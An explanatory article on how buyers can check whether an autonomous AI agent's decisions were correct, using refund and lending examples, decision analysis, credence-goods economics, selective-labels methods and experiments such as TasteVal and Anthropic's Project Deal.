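# Verifying the quality of decisions made by autonomous AI systems

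## How does checking an AI agent's decisions differ from checking that a tool works?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for someone without approval of each step. Typical jobs include handling customer queries, processing refunds, recommending products and managing marketing campaigns, according to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), advice for firms from the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The buyer is the person or organisation that pays for an agent and bears the results of its decisions. The seller is the company that supplies the agent, whether or not that company built the underlying model. Checking, or verifying, a decision means finding out by any method whether that particular decision was correct.

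With most tools, the buyer still makes the decisions. A shop that buys a label printer for returned parcels can print ten labels, scan them and know within minutes that the printer works. The shop still decides whether to accept each return. An AI agent makes that decision too, so testing only that the software runs correctly leaves the quality of its decisions unchecked.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's terms, and pays or refuses. The shop recently extended its returns period from 30 days to 60. A customer writes on day 45 about an unopened kettle, and the agent refuses because the returns period is over. The agent was online, answered in four seconds, opened only records it had permission to open, and ran without a crash or reported fault. But the refusal is wrong, and if the agent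 refuses every claim between day 31 and day 60, the shop's monitoring screen will still show a healthy system. The CMA gives almost the same example, of a refund agent that does not always take an extended returns policy into account.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a live system. A service that supplied customer profiles began to time out, and the system fell back on stored or default values, which had the right format but lacked critical fields. The next step, which decided eligibility, treated the data as complete and approved requests that it should have refused. The logs showed no failures. In the kitchen shop, an order lookup that falls back on the old 30-day period would cause the agent to refuse requests that it should approve.

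In another of Pandey's cases, the speed target itself caused the harm. A decision system had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it met that limit by skipping a step that gathered more information and by switching to a simpler model. Response times looked fine and few requests failed, but some decisions became generic and occasionally wrong. Engineers often call the share of failed requests the error rate, but the error rate of an agent's decisions is the share that were wrong. Pandey, an independent researcher reporting from practice, does not say how many decisions went wrong, so these cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

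### Four questions about the same refund

The shop might want to know whether its agent ran, whether it followed instructions, whether its decision was correct, and whether the outcome was good. People tend to combine these questions into "does it work?", but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Logs and timers are mostly enough to check whether a system ran. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One category, operational monitoring, covers whether the system keeps up a consistent level of service. These checks can miss some failures by agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes "silent failures", in which an agent leaves a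 task incomplete but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no unusual delay. For example, a refund agent might promise the customer a payment and then stop before sending it. The day-45 refusal is harder to spot because the agent finished the task, so there is no missing payment to look for.

To check whether the agent followed instructions, the shop compares the decision with its written terms. That comparison is enough for the kettle, because the terms allow 60 days and the agent allowed 30. Rao and colleagues also have a category for this, functionality monitoring, which concerns whether a system continues to work as intended. But an agent can follow its instructions and still make the wrong decision. Suppose the shop had told the agent to refuse every claim after day 60, and a customer writes on day 70 because the kettle is faulty. The CMA reminds businesses that customers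 have statutory rights over faulty goods, apart from any returns policy in the contract. An agent that follows the shop's rule may then cause the shop to break the law. The CMA therefore asks firms to check that an agent delivers the right results, behaves as intended, and complies with consumer law.

Instructions also don't cover every case. Nothing in the shop's terms covers a customer of ten years who returns an unopened wedding present on day 61. Buyers pay for agents largely because they don't want to write a rule for every such case, so they rely most on the agent's judgement where the instructions give no answer.

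The two things left to check are whether the decision was correct and what its outcome was. None of the six categories that Rao and colleagues list is devoted to the correctness of single decisions. The nearest is human factors monitoring, which covers both high-quality outputs and transparency to the people who use the system. It is tempting to judge the decision by its outcome because the outcome is easier to observe, at least in part. For example, the customer complains or keeps buying, and the returned blender proves to be broken or intact.

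### Correct decisions and good outcomes

A decision is correct if it is at least as good for the buyer's aims as the available alternatives, given what could be known at the time. Its outcome also depends on chance and other people.

Some invented figures make the difference plain. A customer reports that a £40 blender arrived cracked. From long experience the shop knows that nine in ten such claims are honest. Paying a false claim loses the £40. Refusing an honest one costs about £100 in complaints and lost custom. The shop can also have the blender sent back for inspection, which costs £15 and always reveals the truth. For each action, the expected loss is the sum, over the possible situations, of the probability of the situation times the loss that the action would bring in it:

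- pay at once: 0.1 × £40 = £4
- refuse: 0.9 × £100 = £90
- inspect first: £15

Paying at once is the correct decision, even if this customer is the one in ten who lied and the shop loses £40. An agent that refused the liar's claim would have saved the shop money, but its decision would still have been wrong. If the blender were a £400 coffee machine, the expected loss from paying at once would rise to £40, and inspection would become the right choice even though the chance that the customer is lying is the same.

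The separation comes from decision analysis, a discipline that applies engineering methods to choices under uncertainty. Stanford Engineering quotes one of its pioneers, Ron Howard, to the effect that nobody can rate a decision by the quality of the outcome that follows it. Walls (2016), in *What's a Good Decision*, adds two practical difficulties. Results may appear only much later, when a manager would like to judge the decision now. And the manager sees only the results of the option chosen, with usually no way to see what a rejected option would have brought. (A long run of outcomes can still carry some information about the decisions behind it, which is a statistical matter.)

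Two phrases in the definition matter a lot. One is "what could be known". The agent that refused the kettle may have reasoned well from the 30-day figure it had. But the decision was wrong, because the right figure was in the shop's database and the agent could easily have looked it up. The shop bought the whole system, including the lookups, so it gains little from learning that the last step was logical. If the agent had no way to get the correct figure, the verdict would be different.

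The other phrase is "the buyer's aims". Whether to refund the wedding present on day 61 depends on how much the shop values goodwill compared with £60 of stock, and two managers at the same shop could well disagree. Until somebody settles that, a checker (the person, test or AI system that does the checking) has no standard for judging the decision. Some disputes about whether an agent decided well will therefore come from disagreement about what its buyer wanted.

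### Ground truth at once, later or never

Ground truth is the answer or standard people use to judge whether a decision was right. Its availability varies widely between jobs, which probably matters more for checking decisions than how clever the agent is.

Sometimes ground truth is available immediately. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the proof is valid, however unusual its approach, so the buyer doesn't need to trust the agent that found it. The checker doesn't have to be able to find proofs itself. Parts of refund work can be checked the same way. A few lines of code can confirm that day 45 falls within 60 days and that the refund equals the price on the receipt. But these checks only cover the question as stated. A proof checker doesn't establish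 whether the theorem was the one the buyer needed, and the date check is unreliable if someone entered the wrong returns period.

Other decisions can't be checked until later. A bank learns over months or years whether a borrower repays. In its advice on monitoring AI models, IBM notes that a credit decision can take time to validate and recommends that firms meanwhile watch proxy metrics, which can be measured now and tend to move with the true result. The shop also gets delayed evidence when the warehouse inspects a returned blender or a customer wins a dispute through the card company. Such evidence has two weaknesses. A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good, since a reckless loan sometimes gets repaid. The evidence is also incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and the shop hears nothing from a customer who accepts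 an unjust refusal and buys the next kettle elsewhere.

For some decisions, it is never possible to fully determine whether another choice would have been better. Suppose the shop also lets its agent choose how generous to be in borderline cases, and sales rise by 3% over the year. The shop cannot rerun the year to see whether a stricter policy would have done better. An old working paper from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes the same problem with home insulation. A household cannot simply compare its bills before and after installation, because weather and fuel prices change from year to year, and a family that moves in afterwards has no earlier bills. Experiments can help when a buyer has many similar cases to divide between two policies, but not with a single large decision, such as whether to enter a new market.

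These three states describe individual decisions rather than products, since one refund agent produces all three in a morning. The time needed to check a decision also matters. For most refund claims, a reviewer can find the truth by spending twenty minutes with the order history and the customer's messages. The CMA tells businesses that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review these exchanges, but reviewing every claim would use up the working hours that the shop bought the agent to save. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a commentary on the NIST report, lists the lack of reliable ground truth at scale in live operation first among the technical obstacles to monitoring.

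A buyer who doesn't know the right answers can still catch some errors. Pandey describes a service that decided whether a user should have access to a resource. It answered the same question differently depending on whether the request came through the user interface or the API. One of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so comparing them reveals a fault even before anyone knows which is right. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because both may be wrong.

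### Search, experience and credence

Economists met this difficulty in car repair and medicine long before AI agents existed. In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided the qualities of a brand according to when a consumer can judge them. His later paper, *Advertising as Information*, defines a search quality as one that a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, like the style of a dress, and an experience quality as one that a consumer can judge only after buying, like the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Later economists usually apply these terms to whole goods. For example, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists clothes as a search good and wine as an experience good.

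*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The standard example is a repair. The customer can typically tell afterwards whether the work fixed the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). If a car starts again after a mechanic replaces the battery and the alternator, a new battery alone might have been enough. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that the customer therefore still worries after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

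Nelson's older approach of classifying qualities suits AI agents better than classifying whole goods, because a single agent has qualities of every sort. Before signing, the kitchen shop can find out what the refund agent costs and which languages it handles. After a week of use, the shop will know how fast the agent answers and whether its tone annoys people. Even after a year, it may not know what share of the claims the agent refused were valid. The agent is therefore an experience good in speed and a credence good in judgement. A customer who knows nothing about returns law can notice a ten-minute wait in any transaction. To judge a refusal, someone needs the facts of the case, the terms, some knowledge of the law, and a view of what else the agent could have done.

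Uses of agents spread out along this range, roughly from the easiest to judge to the hardest:

| What the agent does | What ordinary use reveals | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a proof for a proof checker | Whether the proof is valid | Whether another theorem would have been more useful |
| Finds the cheapest deal that meets set criteria | Whether the deal meets them | Cheaper deals that the agent missed |
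| Handles refund claims | Speed, tone, complaints | Valid claims refused without protest |
| Approves loans | Which borrowers repaid | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Translates contracts into a language that nobody at the firm reads | Delivery time and layout | A clause that changed its meaning |
| Sets a year's marketing strategy | Sales that year | Sales under a different strategy |

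The order of the rows is rough and can change with what a buyer already knows. Deal-finding is harder to judge than a simple experience good because customers can't assess the deals they were never shown. The CMA wants agent-based comparison services to disclose how much of the market they looked at, which a customer cannot work out from the recommendation alone.

The hidden column also mixes different obstacles to checking. The shop's manager understands refunds and lacks only the time to reread each case. The firm with the translated contract lacks the skill to check it, but could hire a second translator. For the marketing strategy, no amount of time or skill will show how the same year would have gone under a different strategy. The buyer can pay to remove the first two obstacles but only to reduce the third slightly, so "credence good" covers both agents whose buyers could check if they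 paid for it and agents whose buyers could not.

The comparison with the garage is imperfect in one respect. Chiu and Karni assume that the supplier knows the true state of the car and the customer does not. They also treat it as crucial that the same supplier diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. An agent does combine diagnosis and service, since it judges the claim and then acts on its own judgement. But the company that sold the refund agent has never seen the kettle, and it may know no better than the shop whether a particular refusal was right. It tends to know how the agent behaved in testing and what went wrong for other customers, so its advantage lies mainly in knowing the agent's general record. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind between the companies that design or deploy AI systems and the people who use them, who often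 cannot verify a system's quality either before or after use.

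## What do results reveal about the decisions behind them?

A buyer who cannot judge an agent's decisions directly will usually judge them by their results, which most businesses already collect. But results depend partly on luck, and the buyer never sees what the agent's other options would have led to. Some actions, such as refusing a loan, leave no result that would show whether the agent was right.

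### Good decisions that turn out badly

A bet with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, and its failure looks the same as that of a bad bet. The kitchen shop's agent is right to pay claims for cracked £40 blenders at once, although one in ten is false. If the manager reviews only the payments that lost money, she will find about ten in every 100 claims, and each will look like a mistake even though the agent was right to pay it.

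Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can ignore the result when they rate a decision. They gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read this case twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death.

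Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The students rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs and the failure higher in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the true effect is probably larger. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. One was unsure, and the other seven said no but still showed the bias.

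The students may have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment, in which 40 people judged simple money gambles and were told that a fair roulette wheel settled every result. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the rejected option also affected ratings. Participants rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

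Their last experiment is the closest to buying an agent, because it measured willingness to hand over decisions. The 111 participants, all students in a class on decision-making, imagined another student choosing decks of cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. A red first card was a reason to stay with the unknown deck and a black one was a reason to leave it, so switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. But when the other student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide and one became less willing. When the other student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

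These were small samples from one university. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version of a case, and found a bias in the same direction.

Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A buyer who can read everything the agent had in front of it needs that evidence less. Outcomes can also show the odds in a series of similar decisions. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to be good, with decisions that succeed 70% of the time, or poor, with decisions that succeed 50% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the agent is good falls only to 37.5% (0.3 divided by 0.3 + 0.5). Seven successes in ten decisions raise it only to about 70%, but 70 in 100 would make it almost certain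 that the agent is good. This calculation assumes that both kinds of agent would face equally difficult cases, because an agent that receives only easy claims will have good results whatever its judgement.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methods study that uses language models as its example, sets strict conditions for scoring decisions by their outcomes. For instance, the decision-maker must have the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. The obvious alternative is an answer key that lists the right choice in each case, but the researchers could not produce a credible one for their own experiment.

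### What the other choice would have brought

In the gambling experiment, the experimenters told people what the rejected option would have paid. Buyers rarely get this information. For example, a shop can see what a customer spends after it gives her a refund, but not what she would have spent if it had refused.

A buyer can sometimes learn how a different decision would have turned out by running the task again. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses records of AI agents that attempted the same long task several times. Some attempts are equivalent up to a certain point and then diverge. Each branch runs to its end and receives a score, for example from software tests. The researchers then show a model the situation at the fork, without the later work, and ask it to choose a direction. They measure its "taste" as the share of forks at which it picks the direction that turned out better. Luck can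 still decide the comparison if each branch ran only once. The method also needs a task that can restart from the same state, which is normal for software but not for a decision to refuse a customer once she has been told.

### Refused applicants leave no results

Suppose a lending agent receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 570 of those borrowers repay. The 95% repayment rate is high, but the lender can't tell from its records how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. The agent may have decided as many as 970 of the 1,000 applications correctly, if none of those 400 would have repaid, or as few as 570, if all of them would have.

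In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, such as "repaid", and the labels are selective because earlier decisions determined which cases would have one. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme toy example. In lending terms, a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them repay. The lender then has data only on successes, and cannot learn by retraining the model on them whether the other applicants were less likely to repay.

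A lender can use old records to test whether an agent is right to be stricter than its staff, but not whether it is right to be more generous. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans, using its loan officers' past decisions as data. When the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower had defaulted. It had no such record for loans that the system would have approved but an officer had refused.

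### How lenient judges help

Judges who set bail decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Courts see what released defendants do, but not what jailed ones would have done. Released defendants with similar files may not be a reliable guide, because they may differ from the jailed ones in ways that the judge saw in the courtroom but the files leave out.

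Differences between judges offer a way around this. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 and 18 of them reoffend, while the strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 reoffend. An algorithm then ranks the 90 people the lenient judge released by risk and picks the ten riskiest to jail. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who reoffended, the algorithm's policy would release 80 people of whom ten reoffended, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. This comparison uses only observed outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues call the method contraction, because it starts from the lenient judge's releases and shrinks that set.

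Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the near-random assignment of cases, along with other methods, to compare an algorithm with bail judges. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers also checked whether the judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. The simulated gains covered every category of crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. These figures are estimates, not results from a court that used the algorithm. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, Courthouse News reported.

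Contraction never tests the release of anyone whom even the lenient judge jailed. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull imagine a judge who releases almost everyone. The misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the average risk of all defendants, including those whom other judges jail. Since no such judge exists, they estimate that average from how release and misconduct rates vary between real judges. The further such an estimate extrapolates beyond the most lenient real judge, the more it depends on assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when differences between decision-makers determine a prediction rule's error exactly, and concludes that the necessary assumptions are too strong for most purposes.

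A lender that replaces 40 loan officers with a single agent may lose this evidence, because the officers differed in leniency while the agent applies roughly the same standard to everyone. The lender then has to introduce variation on purpose.

### Estimating one policy from another policy's records

A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to each case. If the old policy chose partly at random and the log includes the probability of each choice, a buyer can estimate how a different policy would have done. The usual method is the inverse-propensity estimate, "propensity" being the probability that the old policy gave to the action it took:

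1. For each logged case, find the action that the new policy would have chosen.
2. If it differs from the logged action, count the case as zero.
3. If it matches, divide the observed reward by the probability of the logged action.
4. Add up these figures and divide by the number of all cases, including the zeros.

The estimate is V = (1/n) Σ mᵢrᵢ/pᵢ, where n is the number of cases, rᵢ is the reward in case i, pᵢ is the probability of the logged action, and mᵢ is 1 if the two policies match in that case and 0 otherwise.

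Suppose the kitchen shop's agent answers late returns with either cash or a voucher. It gives long-standing customers cash with probability 0.8 and new customers cash with probability 0.2. The reward is the profit from each customer over the next three months. The shop wants to know what would happen if everyone got cash, and it has ten logged cases:

| Customer | Action | Cases | Probability of the action | Profit per case | Contribution to "cash for everyone" |
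|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | Cash | 4 | 0.8 | £50 | 4 × £50 ÷ 0.8 = £250 |
| Long-standing | Voucher | 1 | 0.2 | £40 | £0 |
| New | Cash | 1 | 0.2 | £10 | £10 ÷ 0.2 = £50 |
| New | Voucher | 4 | 0.8 | £20 | £0 |

The contributions total £300, so giving everyone cash would earn an estimated £30 per customer, less than the £33 the current policy earned. If the manager had averaged only the five customers who got cash, her estimate would have been £42, and she would have changed the policy for the worse. That average is too high because four of the five were long-standing customers, who spend more anyway. Dividing by the probability of getting cash corrects for this imbalance. Only one new customer in five gets cash, so the one in the log counts five times, for herself and for the four who got vouchers.

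The correction gives that one customer a large effect on the estimate. If she had brought in £60 instead of £10, the estimate would have risen from £30 to £55. The problem grows quickly for agents that take many steps. If an agent chooses between two equally likely actions at each of ten steps, only one run in 1,024 will match a given plan throughout, and that run will count 1,024 times.

The method fails completely for actions that the old policy never tried. If new customers had always received vouchers, the log would contain no new customers who received cash, and there would be no probability to divide by. With the same long-standing customers, the formula would still give £25, because it would count the profit from new customers as zero without warning. The log would be the same whether cash would have brought in nothing from new customers or £100 from each.

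Statisticians who want exact answers assume "strict overlap", which means that every kind of case had a real chance of each action. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes this to get exact results from data in which some outcomes are missing. It also assumes that the recorded facts account for why they are missing. If a judge acted on something that nobody wrote down, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

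A lender could create overlap by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. Wei (2020) studied when this is worth the cost, in a simplified model that ignores differences between applicants. If the lender wants the highest average return over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance, however bad the results so far. If it values money now more than money later, the best policy is a threshold rule, and the lender eventually stops learning.

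### Replay, shadow running and trials

Replay, also called backtesting, means giving an agent old cases and comparing its choices with the recorded ones. It is inexpensive and does not affect the people in the records, though a buyer may have no right to use their data for it. Replay can compare choices even when the old log contains no probabilities, but it shows results only where the agent would have done what the staff did. It also works badly for conversations, because the agent might ask the customer for something, such as a photograph, that the old record does not contain.

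In shadow running, the agent receives live cases and makes its decisions, but nobody acts on them. The buyer can see how the agent handles current data and how often it disagrees with the staff. As in replay, the buyer can't see what would have happened if the agent's decisions had been followed in the cases where they disagreed. Suppose a shadow agent would approve 100 applicants whom the loan officers refused. If a default costs £1,000 and refusing a good borrower costs £200, the agent's choices in those cases could be anywhere from £100,000 worse than the officers' to £20,000 better. D'Amour derives a range for this kind of comparison that also widens in proportion to the share of cases that people refused and the AI system would have accepted. Shadow running becomes hard to defend if the agent raises an alarm about a patient and the hospital ignores it to avoid interfering with the test.

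A randomised trial can show what the rejected action would have done, because it assigns actions to cases at random. The lender could approve 20 of those 100 disputed applicants, chosen at random. It would lose at most £20,000 and learn roughly what share of the 100 would repay.

A trial can also leave the final decision with people. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly divides cases between staff who see an AI system's recommendation and staff who don't. Suppose each group handles 1,000 loan applications and approves 600, and 60 borrowers default in the group without AI but 45 in the group with it. Because the split is random, both groups had about the same number of applicants who would default if approved. The group with AI approved 15 fewer of them, so it must have refused about 15 more. Since both groups refused 400 people, it also refused about 15 fewer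 good borrowers. The lender can work this out without knowing which of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

The method assumes that a borrower's behaviour depends only on whether she got the loan, not on how the lender decided or what happened to other applicants. It also compares staff who use AI with staff who don't. For an agent that decides without staff, the trial still gives only a range, though a narrower one than either group alone would give.

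Some trials would be wrong to run. A court can't jail people at random for the sake of an experiment, and a shop can't refuse customers their legal rights over faulty goods. Even approving loans at random can do harm, by leaving people with debts they can't repay. Random choice is easiest to justify in borderline cases, where nobody has good reason to think one action better for the person affected. Other trials are impossible, either because the decision comes only once or because the groups being compared affect each other. If an agent sets prices for half of a shop's customers, the other half may hear about them and change what they buy.

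When no trial is possible, expert opinion may be the only evidence available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model in the ordinary way on neurological patients whose outcomes are certain. For patients whose recovery nobody observed, it uses specialists' guesses about what would have happened, which it calls imperfect but clinically meaningful.

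### Testing choices apart from execution

A good decision can also fail because someone carried it out badly. To separate the quality of the decision from the quality of the execution, a buyer can keep the execution the same and change only who decides. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research. The model under test, called the "Researcher", described experiments and interpreted their results but never wrote the code. A separate "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, carried out every experiment and reported back. Human experts worked under the same conditions with the same Coder, which was not told whether it was working for a person or a model.

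TasteVal has eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

The main score measures how efficiently a Researcher uses computing time. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach her final score and the model passes that score after 20, the model gets 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model does worse, and the expert passed its final score after ten hours, it gets 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Each model attempts each task six times, and the overall score is a geometric mean over runs and then tasks. (Models far from the human level get their scores through comparisons with other models in between.)

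Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final results were only 1.14 times as good as the experts', measured from a weak starting solution, so its advantage was mostly speed. The trend also depends on the measure. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

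This design avoids many of the problems with judging by results. Several runs of the same task reduce the effect of luck, other runs show what different choices would have achieved, and failed ideas are scored along with successful ones. Luck still matters within a run. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell a better idea from a lucky result.

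The score covers a whole series of choices, about 24 experiments per run for Opus 5.5, and doesn't show which of them were good. It also depends on the tasks, the time limit, the Coder and the experts, and a model's advantage can vary enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts. TasteVal also gives every Researcher its problem, so a model that investigates problems efficiently could score well even if it would choose worthless ones itself.

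## Do people notice when an AI system decides badly for them?

Few buyers run randomised trials or compare an agent with recruited experts. Most rely on their own impression of how well it is doing. Researchers have tested how accurate these impressions are in experiments where the researchers knew how good an AI system was and the participants had to work it out.

### Agents that haggled for their owners

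In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a market for used belongings among 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. An agent with these instructions then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting the participant. Everyone had $100 to spend, and participants later exchanged the real goods.

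Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Participants then saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey before learning which market was real or that the models differed.

Opus bargained better than Haiku. In the mixed markets, participants closed about 2.07 more deals when Opus represented them. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. When Opus was buying, it paid $2.45 less for the same item. One broken folding bike went to the same person for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

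The survey answers hardly reflect this. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They rated their satisfaction with Opus deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

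Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the ranking is weak evidence for that. In a group of 28, at least 20 would have to prefer Opus before the usual statistical test could rule out chance. Even if 70% of all users would prefer the stronger model's results, a group this size would reach 20 only about half the time. The split of 17 to 11 is therefore consistent with nobody being able to tell the difference, but also with a clear majority being able to. The fairness scores also have a weakness, since an average near the middle of the scale can come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

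Survey participants also ranked bundles of goods and were not asked which agent had bargained badly. A participant might see that her bike sold for less and still prefer that bundle because it included a lamp she liked.

A few dollars per item may not have been noticeable. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so $3.64 was a large share of the price but a small sum, and participants were spending money they had been given. Prices of used goods also vary a lot. Ordinary users would probably look harder if more money were at stake, but they couldn't compare what several agents had done with the same instructions, as the participants could.

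Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls the experiment a pilot. The 69 participants were employees who volunteered, and they may have been more forgiving than paying customers. Only 52 of them finished the survey, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Some mistakes were easy to see, such as when one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Owners could also see whether an agent had followed their instructions about style. One agent haggled throughout as an exasperated cowboy, at its owner's request. But style had little to do with results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether it sold an item or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on the sale price.

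### Sixteen rounds with a biased algorithm

Participants in the Anthropic market judged the results once, so their answers can't show whether people get better with practice. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, gave people 16 rounds to learn. In each round, participants had 60 seconds to estimate the number of dots in a picture, which contained between 942 and 3,084. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. More accurate guesses earned more money.

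The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled the total up to the whole picture. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were consistently too low.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,263 people to four groups. Everyone got the algorithm's advice. Some also got an explanation of how the algorithm worked, with the sampled areas marked on the picture, and some learned the true number after each round. The table shows the average gap between people's revised guesses and either the advice or the truth, measured as a difference in natural logarithms. A gap of 0.48 means that a typical guess was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6, and a gap of 0.90 means a factor of about 2.5.

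| What participants got besides the advice | Gap between guess and advice | Gap between guess and truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Explanation of the algorithm | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Right answer after each round | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.79 |

People weren't told in the explanation that the estimates were too low, but they could work that out from the marked areas. Those who saw the explanation gave answers further from the advice, but no closer to the truth. Biermann and colleagues suggest that these participants detected the bias but had no better estimate of their own.

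Part of the loss in accuracy came from guesses of zero and other absurdly low numbers, which were more common among people who saw the explanation. The researchers considered confusion, irritation and a wish to skip the task as possible reasons, but could not settle on one. When guesses below 100 are excluded, the explanation reduces accuracy much less, though the effect is still just significant (p = 0.047). The researchers therefore conclude only that explaining the algorithm did not improve accuracy.

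Revealing the right answer nearly halved the gap between people's guesses and the true number, but this doesn't prove that they learned to judge the algorithm. They could have ignored the algorithm and used the true number from the last picture, which is a good starting point for the next one. They could also have learned how good their own guesses were. The experiment had no group that got the right answers but no advice, which would have helped to separate these effects.

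The researchers have become more cautious about these results. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, states that people in this setting "cannot verify the algorithm's quality" and that explanation "remarkably decreases" their performance. In the 2025 version, the argument about credence goods is in an appendix, with a warning that such results depend heavily on the task. The appendix also quotes participants who did recognize that the algorithm was inaccurate. One wrote that it consistently underestimated the number of dots, and another thought it overestimated them.

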